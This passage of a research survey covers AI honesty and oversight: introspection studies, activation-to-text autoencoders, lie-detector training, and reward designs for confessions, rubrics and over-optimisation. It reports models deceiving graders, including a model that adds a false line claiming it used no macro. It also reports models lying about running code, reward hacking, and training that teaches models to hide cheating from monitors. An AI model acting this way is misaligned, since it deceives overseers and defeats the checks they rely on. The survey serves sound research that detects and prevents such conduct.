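The persona was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless it had trained on examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. An automated attacker could also manipulate the persona into passing harmful content after about four attempts on average.

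### Whether models can observe their own states

Researchers have tested more directly whether a model can detect something about its own processing. They do this by changing its activations, the lists of numbers the network computes for each word or word fragment. For example, they might find the pattern that represents the sea, add it while the model processes text about something else, and ask whether the model detects an unusual thought.

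*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises the results of such experiments. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added concepts to a large model's internal states and found that it could sometimes report that something unusual had happened, and occasionally name the concept. The production models he tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a change. Later studies found that models are far better at detecting a change than at identifying it. Models also can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of the text they are reading, so they may be noticing only that something is odd.

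Smaller models may not detect injected thoughts at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that changing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to say it detected an injected thought, but also more likely to say yes to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This general shift towards yes explained the whole effect. The paper notes that much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4 in Lindsey's study, may not have this problem.

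*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models to say at which of ten positions in a text the researchers had added a concept, or to answer "none", because a general tendency to say yes wouldn't help a model find the position. Models could sometimes do this task. The study traced the ability to two groups of components, one that influences whether the model reports any change and another, later in the network, that helps choose the position. Interfering with the first group could prevent a report even when the second had information about the location, so a network can contain information about its own state and still fail to report it.

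An evaluator needs to know much more than whether someone has tampered with an activation. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer a wide range of questions about itself. They gave the model a new role, called the observer, alongside its usual role as an assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can access the computation behind the assistant's answers, but describes the assistant in the third person.

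Some training questions asked what the assistant was about to do, and the researchers took the correct answers from five samples of its behaviour. Others asked about a response the assistant had written under hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. In both cases, the correct answer depended on something the observer couldn't see, so an observer that modelled the assistant accurately had an advantage over one that only said what sounded plausible.

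The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misconduct that the training had not covered, including flattery, cheating on coding tasks and lying about having run code. The assistant answered without writing out any reasoning first, which made the misconduct harder to spot.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
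| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model that reads the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

In one case, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run the code.

The researchers trained two larger outside models on the same questions about Qwen to test whether access to the assistant's own weights mattered. These models scored 0.684 and 0.647. The gap between their scores and the observer's probably exaggerates the benefit of access, because an outside model without this training had scored 0.828. The observer still beat that model by 0.079 on average. However, it did no better than the best alternative on lies about running code or being an AI, and slightly worse on lies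 about dangerous science. The coding test had only 40 examples.

Reinforcement learning that taught the observer to reason for longer raised its score when reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, but the observer still scored higher when it answered immediately. The scoring method may explain part of the difference, because the researchers used the observer's stated probability when it reasoned and the network's own probabilities for each answer when it did not.

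These are among the best results so far for getting a model to report on its own behavior, but the method depends on training questions whose answers researchers can check.

### Reading internal states as text

An evaluator could instead bypass the model's answers and translate its activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the original activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

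average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reward doesn't depend on whether a person finds the description convincing, so imitating an evaluator's beliefs has no direct advantage. The reward also doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another model, then penalised it for drifting too far from its starting point.

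The descriptions have revealed information missing from models' output. In tests, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a program after being told not to, and added a line stating that it had used none. Its visible output did not explain why. The descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They examined 50 randomly chosen points in each response and counted the response if the description of any of them showed this suspicion. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses were counted. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, and both of the sessions counted were about designing tests.

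No one can check directly what the model believed. But the rate rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened it. The rate also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic.

A simpler experiment shows that a description can capture something that affects the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they made this change strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced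 odd text.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For instance, the description of a passage about Korean history included a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring points in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Each activation also takes around 500 words and word fragments to describe, so reading the descriptions for all of a long transcript is impractical.

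Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain information that the model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B pieces of writing and asked about the author's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and with almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions of its own activations than from the writing. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the writing alone, so this particular gap between what a model represents and what it can report may disappear as models improve.

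The descriptions were less helpful in explaining why the model made mistakes. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one more with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they used the description to guess whether the mark had influenced its answer, then removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

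Longer training sometimes made the descriptions worse. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book or the method the model used to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstructor kept getting better at recovering the activations. This resembles over-optimisation, because information that helps rebuild an activation isn't always what an auditor needs.

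Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they used it only for the last 50 steps. The judge could only check claims against the text the model had read, so it could not check claims about what the model was thinking.

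## What happens when a system's reports affect its own reward

In OpenAI's confession experiments, a model that admits to bad conduct keeps the reward it earned for that conduct. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where offenders earn a reward for turning themselves in and keep what they gained. The model then has little reason to lie about cheating, but also no reason to stop. If the model loses its reward when it admits to cheating, both cheating and admitting it become less attractive.

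The SmartVault's evaluators can't avoid this problem by leaving the reward unchanged, because if honest answers never lowered a plan's score, a plan that steals the diamond would score as well as before.

### Separate and linked rewards

Suppose honest work on a hard programming task earns 0.1 points on average, while cheating earns 0.6. The model then reports on its conduct and earns one more point if a judge accepts the report. The judge accepts 90% of honest reports, so an honest report is worth 0.9 points on average.

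Developers can keep the two rewards separate or link them. If they are linked, a model loses its task reward when it admits cheating, and loses both rewards when the judge detects a false denial. The judge detects a false denial with probability q, which is 0.5 in the first column.

| | Separate rewards | Linked rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, honest report | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |
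| Cheating, then admitting it | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Cheating, then denying it | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | (0.6 + 1) × (1 − q) = 1.6(1 − q) |

With separate rewards, training favours a model that cheats and admits it. If the rewards are linked, admitting to cheating always earns less than honest work, so training favours honest work as long as denial also earns less. Honest work earns 1 and denial earns an average of 1.6(1 − q), where q is the chance that the judge detects a false denial, so q must exceed 0.375. A judge who detects half of all false denials is good enough, because denial then earns 0.8. If the judge detects only one in five, denial earns 1.28, and training favours cheating and lying about it.

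With that weaker judge, separate rewards would still produce honest reports, since denial would earn 1.4 and admission 1.5. Denial earns a higher reward only when q is below 0.1. For any q between 0.1 and 0.375, linking the rewards therefore leads a model that would have cheated openly to hide its cheating.

The link works only if the judge can check reports, but evaluators wanted the reports because they couldn't check the conduct. They can raise q, the chance of exposing a false denial, by investigating some cases closely. If they investigate half of all denials and expose 80% of the false ones among them, q is 0.4, which is just enough here.

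In the two-part design that Christiano described in 2022, the answers affect the reward only for the part that proposes plans, so the part that answers loses no reward by exposing a bad plan. But the two parts share a network, so training the planner also changes the network that produces the answers.

### Heavier penalties

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) analyses the choice between open and concealed cheating. Cheating earns a reward of 1, which the model forfeits if a monitor catches it. The monitor catches open cheating with probability d₀ and concealed cheating with probability d_K. Concealment has an extra cost c, and both kinds of cheating share a cost k. Their expected payoffs are:

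open cheating: 1 − d₀ − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Concealment is therefore the better strategy whenever d₀ − d_K is greater than c. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, this is true for any c below 0.7. Without the penalty, concealment would take effort and bring no benefit.

Developers can add a penalty of φ on top of the lost reward. Both kinds of cheating then earn less reward, but the condition for preferring concealment becomes (1 + φ)(d₀ − d_K) > c, which is easier to meet. A large enough penalty makes even concealed cheating earn less than honest work, but in one of the paper's examples it had to be more than 8.7 times the reward. If the monitor sometimes flags innocent work, honest models would receive the same penalty.

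Simulated learning led to the same outcomes as the formulas, except that concealed cheating did not always spread within a run if it was very rare at the start.

### Using internal readings as the reward

Training shapes a model's statements along with the rest of its behaviour. Instead of basing the reward on those statements, developers could take it from a probe that reads the network's internal activity. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, did this to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, *Features as Rewards*, 2026).

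They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check Gemma's factual claims by searching the web. They used its verdicts to train four probes, which work in sequence:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in a response.
2. A second estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When a claim looks false, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. A third probe scores retractions.
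4. A fourth probe scores corrections.

Reinforcement learning used the scores from the last two probes as its reward. Computing these scores cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,000.

The full system, which chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from fixing individual claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the response as Gemma wrote it, which made later errors less likely. Untrained Gemma, with the same detectors and its own inserted corrections, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so training and the choice among attempts account for only about half of the improvement.

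Prasad and colleagues took precautions against the model raising its probe scores without becoming more accurate. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could raise its score only by writing different text. The researchers also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so nonsense that scored well on a probe would receive little reward.

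The results showed no sign that the model had learned to evade these precautions. It made almost as many factual claims per response as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become noncommittal. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred its responses to the original model's 50.9% of the time. The reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might change this.

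Another test shows why internal readings are attractive. The researchers generated 256 corrections for each false claim and used either the probes or Gemma's written ratings to choose the best. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the corrections that its ratings left out. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, suggests that a model might not use such information because, for example, it is unsure whether the task calls for facts or fiction, or because earlier training rewarded confident answers.

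But the researchers trained the probes on Gemini's verdicts and also used Gemini to grade the final results, although they checked samples by hand. Relying on Gemini is reasonable for claims that a web search can settle. A probe for the SmartVault would need correctly labelled examples of undetectable thefts, which nobody has, and a probe trained on easier cases could end up simulating an evaluator.

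An accurate probe can also make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

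Goodfire's model could earn a high reward by retracting a doubtful claim. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case, in which a successful lie earns more than the truth. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an assistant's instructions mention that an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users because of a faulty filter. A company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

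The researchers used 5% of the examples, with correct labels, to train a lie detector on the model's internal activity. Simulated evaluators then used the detector to compare the answers in the remaining examples. They gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The Bradley–Terry formula converted these scores into choices, so the evaluators preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these choices, and the detector influenced the training only through them.

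If the detector caught each lie at random with probability q, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q, which is less than the reward for telling the truth once q exceeds one third. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, the detector had to catch roughly 70% to 75% of lies. Below that level, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers. Training against a detector can teach a model to conceal what the detector looks for, so lies aren't caught at random. The threshold of 0.375 in the programming example is probably too low for the same reason.

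Cundy and Gleave compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns directly from the evaluators' choices between the prepared answers instead of trying out its own. Three of the models they examined show the difference:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
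| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With DPO, the rate of lying stayed below 25% for realistic detectors and rose gradually as the detectors got worse. A model trained this way has less opportunity to learn which lies evade detection.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed lying towards zero, while a weak one produced a model that mostly told undetected lies. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90%. Cundy and Gleave could raise detection from about 68% to 91% by accepting false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%, which seems worthwhile.

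They recommend using only those detectors of this kind that catch more than 90% of lies in relevant cases. They also recommend training on prepared answers, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and extra detectors that are not used in training.

Some of these conditions may be hard to meet with larger models. Lie detectors tend to get more accurate as models grow, but larger reward models may also need fewer examples to learn that undetected lies get the highest reward. In the experiments, a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying because it reproduced the flawed incentive more closely. Developers of reasoning models also now tend to use weaker drift penalties. The study covered one dataset with simulated evaluators, and Llama had already been trained to be honest, so the exact thresholds will probably differ elsewhere.

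### Can this kind of training be made safe?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky opposes such training on principle: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an online essay, quotes and accepts this, but argues that training can reduce bad conduct much faster than it damages the detector. In its example, a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as cheating. Almost all of the other 16 are honest, so rewarding them mostly strengthens honest work.

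This is convincing about the start of training, but the balance can shift as open cheating disappears. A lot depends on how well honest work is rewarded, because training puts much less pressure on a detector when good conduct is also the easiest way to score well. Goodfire's model had an easy and honest way to earn its reward, whereas in Cundy and Gleave's experiments the truth earned half as much reward as a successful lie.

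The essay ranks four arrangements from most to least dangerous:

1. Training adjusts the network directly to change the probe's reading.
2. The probe's reading only contributes to the reward.
3. The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, as at Goodfire.
4. The system has separate parts for beliefs and values, and the reward never directly changes the beliefs.

According to the paper, the last will probably be very difficult with language models, and the paper's own argument probably fails against a superintelligence that tries to defeat the probe.

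Recent experiments give the supporters some encouragement. *HACKTRACE* (2026) used readings of a model's internal states to penalise cheating on programming tasks. Without the penalty, 95.9% of Qwen3-14B's solutions that passed the tests were cheats. With a strong penalty, the share fell to 4.0%, and the detector could still distinguish cheating from honest work almost perfectly. Weak penalties did not suppress the cheating. In another comparison, a penalty based on the best internal detector left a cheating rate of 1.5%, about 2.5 percentage points lower than one based on self-reports, but it also produced slightly fewer honest solutions.

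Opponents also worry about losing an independent check. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops flagging its answers, they can no longer learn much from that detector about whether the model is honest. They could keep other detectors out of training or build a new one afterwards. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity probes regained their high accuracy when retrained after this kind of training. This is good evidence for toxic language, but lies are harder to verify, and building a new lie detector requires examples of lies that someone has already identified.

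### Repairing the task instead

Developers can also use a report to fix whatever made cheating rewarding. If they close the loophole in the programming task, so that cheating earns nothing on the task, and keep the rewards separate, honest work still earns 1.0, while cheating earns 0.9 with an admission and 0.5 with a denial. Honest work now earns the most, and the model never loses reward for telling the truth. In the payoff model of *Fixed or just hidden?*, concealed cheating then earns −c − k whether or not the monitor catches it, so concealment only lowers the payoff.

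A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes how developers could use an internal detector of cheating without rewarding the model for fooling it. They watch the detector's readings during training but leave them out of the reward. When signs of cheating increase, they stop and look for tasks on which the model has suddenly improved. They read its solutions, find the loophole and repair every task that shares it. Then they resume training from a version of the model saved before the cheating began. The model could still learn to cheat in a way the detector misses, but only by chance, and the developers wouldn't notice.

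Reports of loopholes are often easier to check than reports of good conduct. A developer can give the reported instructions to a weaker model. If the model's score jumps on tasks it could not otherwise solve, the loophole is real, even if no person would have found it.

Where developers can't avoid a penalty for cheating, *Fixed or just hidden?* suggests adding a larger reward for reports than concealed cheating earns. With the judge who detects one false denial in five, an admission would have to earn more than 1.28 points to beat denial. But honest work earns only 1.0, so a model would do best by cheating in order to confess. Developers can avoid this by rewarding only reports of loopholes that the model hasn't exploited. They would then have to guard against invented loopholes, which the test with the weaker model would expose.

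A simpler option is to discard any attempt in which the model admits cheating. The attempt then has no effect on training, so the model isn't rewarded for the cheating or penalised for the admission. But unreported cheating stays in the training data and earns its full reward.

Discarding whole models has a similar weakness, as another comment on the essay shows. Suppose a company's training method produces an aligned model 60% of the time, a detectably misaligned one 30% of the time and an undetectably misaligned one 10% of the time. If the company discards every model it catches and tries again, the chance of ending up with a misaligned model is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Training against the detector would be better only if it brought the chance below that. If it only made the detectable cases undetectable, the chance would be 40%. The essay's author objects that a real model may behave well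 in some situations and badly in others, so it doesn't fit neatly into one of these groups.

Training usually rewards a report on its own, without subtracting the reward the model will lose when developers use the report to close the loophole. But a model that cared about its future rewards could still have a reason to keep a useful loophole secret. Some faults are also hard to repair even after an honest report. A programmer can fix a test that accepts the wrong answer, but no single line of code makes a reward model overvalue confident prose.

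## Turning true answers into a score that survives optimisation

Honest answers would give evaluators facts, but those facts must still be turned into a score for training. ARC treats this step as a separate problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher, lists what ARC would need to align a powerful AI system. Most of the items concern predicting what a network will do from its internal structure, and an optional one is a tool for telling whether outputs look good for the right reasons. A separate item, "something to align to", is a precisely defined function that takes in a model's outputs, or states of the world, and returns a score for how good they are. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and says ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

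Even if every answer is honest and correct, developers still have to choose the questions, decide how much each answer counts, and keep the total reliable when a system searches hard for high scores.

### A question nobody asked

Suppose the SmartVault's evaluators score each plan by asking four questions. Plan A bolts steel shutters over the windows, which damages the walls. Plan B cuts the whole district's electricity so thieves can't use their drills.

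| Question | Points for "yes" | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Is everyone in the building unhurt? | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Is the building undamaged? | 1 | No | Yes |
| Did the plan cost less than $1,000? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The district includes a hospital. Every answer about plan B is true, and the search chooses plan B. The evaluators would have rejected it if they had known about the hospital, but they asked only about the building.

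They could add a question about the electricity supply. The search would then return the best-scoring plan that leaves the power on, but that plan might block the road fire engines use.

The points can also fail to match the owner's preferences. A plan that loses the diamond but does well on everything else scores 5, the same as a plan that keeps the diamond but injures a guard, damages a wall and costs $2,000.

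### Rubrics as rewards

Developers who train language models with rubrics face the same choices, because they need a formula to combine a judge's verdicts on separate criteria into one reward. Rubrics are mostly used for open-ended tasks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they can also help when a program can check the final answer, because they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer.

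Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria that a judge could check one at a time. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The simplest way to combine the judge's verdicts is a weighted sum:

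reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has four criteria. The response should tell the user to call an ambulance (essential), ask how long the pain has lasted (important), advise rest (optional) and avoid suggesting that the user take someone else's medicine (pitfall). The criteria's weights add up to 2.9. A response that says only "call an ambulance now" meets the first and last criteria and scores 1.9/2.9, or 66%. A response that never mentions an ambulance but meets the other three criteria also scores 66%.

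Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better in their main tests. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
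| Judge's rating compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench uses rubrics, so it favours models trained in this way. But a model trained on the science rubrics also did up to 7% better, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions than one trained on ratings without a rubric. General criteria applied to every prompt, such as "the response is concise", worked less well because they missed what each prompt specifically required.

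### Higher scores, worse answers

Later experiments found that training on a rubric can make responses worse even when the judge applies it well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a medical model before and after rubric training in which a strong judge scored the responses. When three leading models used the rubric to compare responses, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

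The rubrics' criteria may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. This correlation doesn't prove that the lack of penalties caused the decline.

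*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points to a different cause, the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. They measured *coverage*, the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. They also measured *appropriateness*, its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

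The incentive was visible before training began, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3, but neither difference was noticeable because rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point. A model could therefore raise its reward by leaving out the key advice and mentioning one more medical term.

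The researchers then kept the criteria but combined them differently. In one version, they sorted the criteria into groups, and a response earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. If a group contains an easy criterion and a hard one that the model meets 10% of the time, learning to meet the easy one earns only a tenth of the group's points on average. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the group's points for a failure such as delaying urgent care.

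| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum was partly responsible. But every trained version still scored far below the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, and relevant but unrequested material still earned reward. Missing penalties probably explain some of the remaining loss as well, which would make the two papers' explanations compatible.

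The damage also depended on the task. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers could not explain. In science, ProRubric, which groups the criteria and rewrites each group as a whole, recovered 7.5 points. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them, or rewriting them one by one, recovered at most 3.2.

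### What selection does to errors

Even if developers ask sensible questions and combine the answers well, some error will remain in the score, and a search for high scores tends to pick options with errors in their favour. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and the same variance. A plan that scores 4 might be excellent, or it might be fairly good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for its expected value. With means of zero, a plan that scores p has

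expected value = p × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

When the variances are equal, the expected value is p/2, so a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. Cutting the error variance to a quarter raises the expected value to p/1.25, or 0.8p, so a plan with the same score is worth 3.2 on average.

The effect is clearer if a search chooses the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans whose true values have a variance of 1:

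| Error variance | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

The best plan has the lowest average score, because the search had no lucky errors to choose from.

Suppose three quarters of the original error variance came from facts the evaluators lacked. Honest answers could remove that part and move the search from the first row to the second. The remaining quarter might come from bad weights, misapplied criteria and questions nobody asked, and more honest answers would not reduce it.

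When a score's errors are normally distributed and independent of value, a higher score always means a higher expected value. Searching harder therefore improves the result, although the score increasingly overstates its value. Other kinds of error can make extra search useless or harmful. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that accurate scoring matters most among the highest-scoring responses, because training moves a model towards them.

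### Rare but enormous errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Formally, the probability of an error greater than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose a few plans exploit flaws that add between 50 and 5,000 points to their scores, regardless of how good the plans are. Once a search has found several of these plans, the highest-scoring plan will almost always be the one with the largest error. On average, it will be no better than a plan picked at random.

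*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this. If errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, then as the required score rises, the expected value of the options that reach it falls back to the average for all options. If the errors have a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

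Heavy tails can also defeat the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers usually measure drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in ten million responses, and a flaw gives it a million points. A trained model that writes it once in 10,000 responses gains about 100 points per response on average. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0006, compared with about 5.9 for always choosing the best of 1,000 responses. The penalty barely affects the trained model because it behaves normally almost all the time.

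Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for ordinary model-written text roughly followed a normal distribution. The researchers also searched for nonsense text that this model would score highly. If 1% of responses had used the highest-scoring text they found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13. These results suggest that rewards from the reward models of that time had light tails, although rewards from other sources could behave differently.

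A simple precaution is to cap the reward. Rubric rewards are already capped between 0 and 1, but the medical model still got worse. Padding its answers raised their score and lowered their quality, so the score's errors were not independent of value. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorems about light tails assume this independence, which they acknowledge does not seem to hold in practice.

### Measuring over-optimisation

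Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation carefully, in 2022. Having people judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

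They did this both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy chooses one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. At d = 5, the chosen responses are no better than the starting model's ordinary ones, even though their proxy score is higher than at any smaller d.

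Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues think the gold reward declines mainly because of responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Independent noise alone would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but would not make the gold reward fall.

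*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, it grows roughly in proportion to

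√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. The improvement stops growing once either the data or the allowed drift runs out. They tested the effect of data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward they reached. A straight line in M explained only 57.1%, although log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%.

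If the formula holds, preference data has sharply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the possible improvement by only about 41%. The allowed drift should grow in proportion to log M, since more drift than that risks over-optimising.

### Testing reward models in advance

Developers want to know how well a reward model will work before they train a language model with it. Benchmarks usually test whether the reward model prefers the better of several prepared responses. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models that suited the language model being trained scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. After reinforcement learning with each of them, the language model's results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best result.

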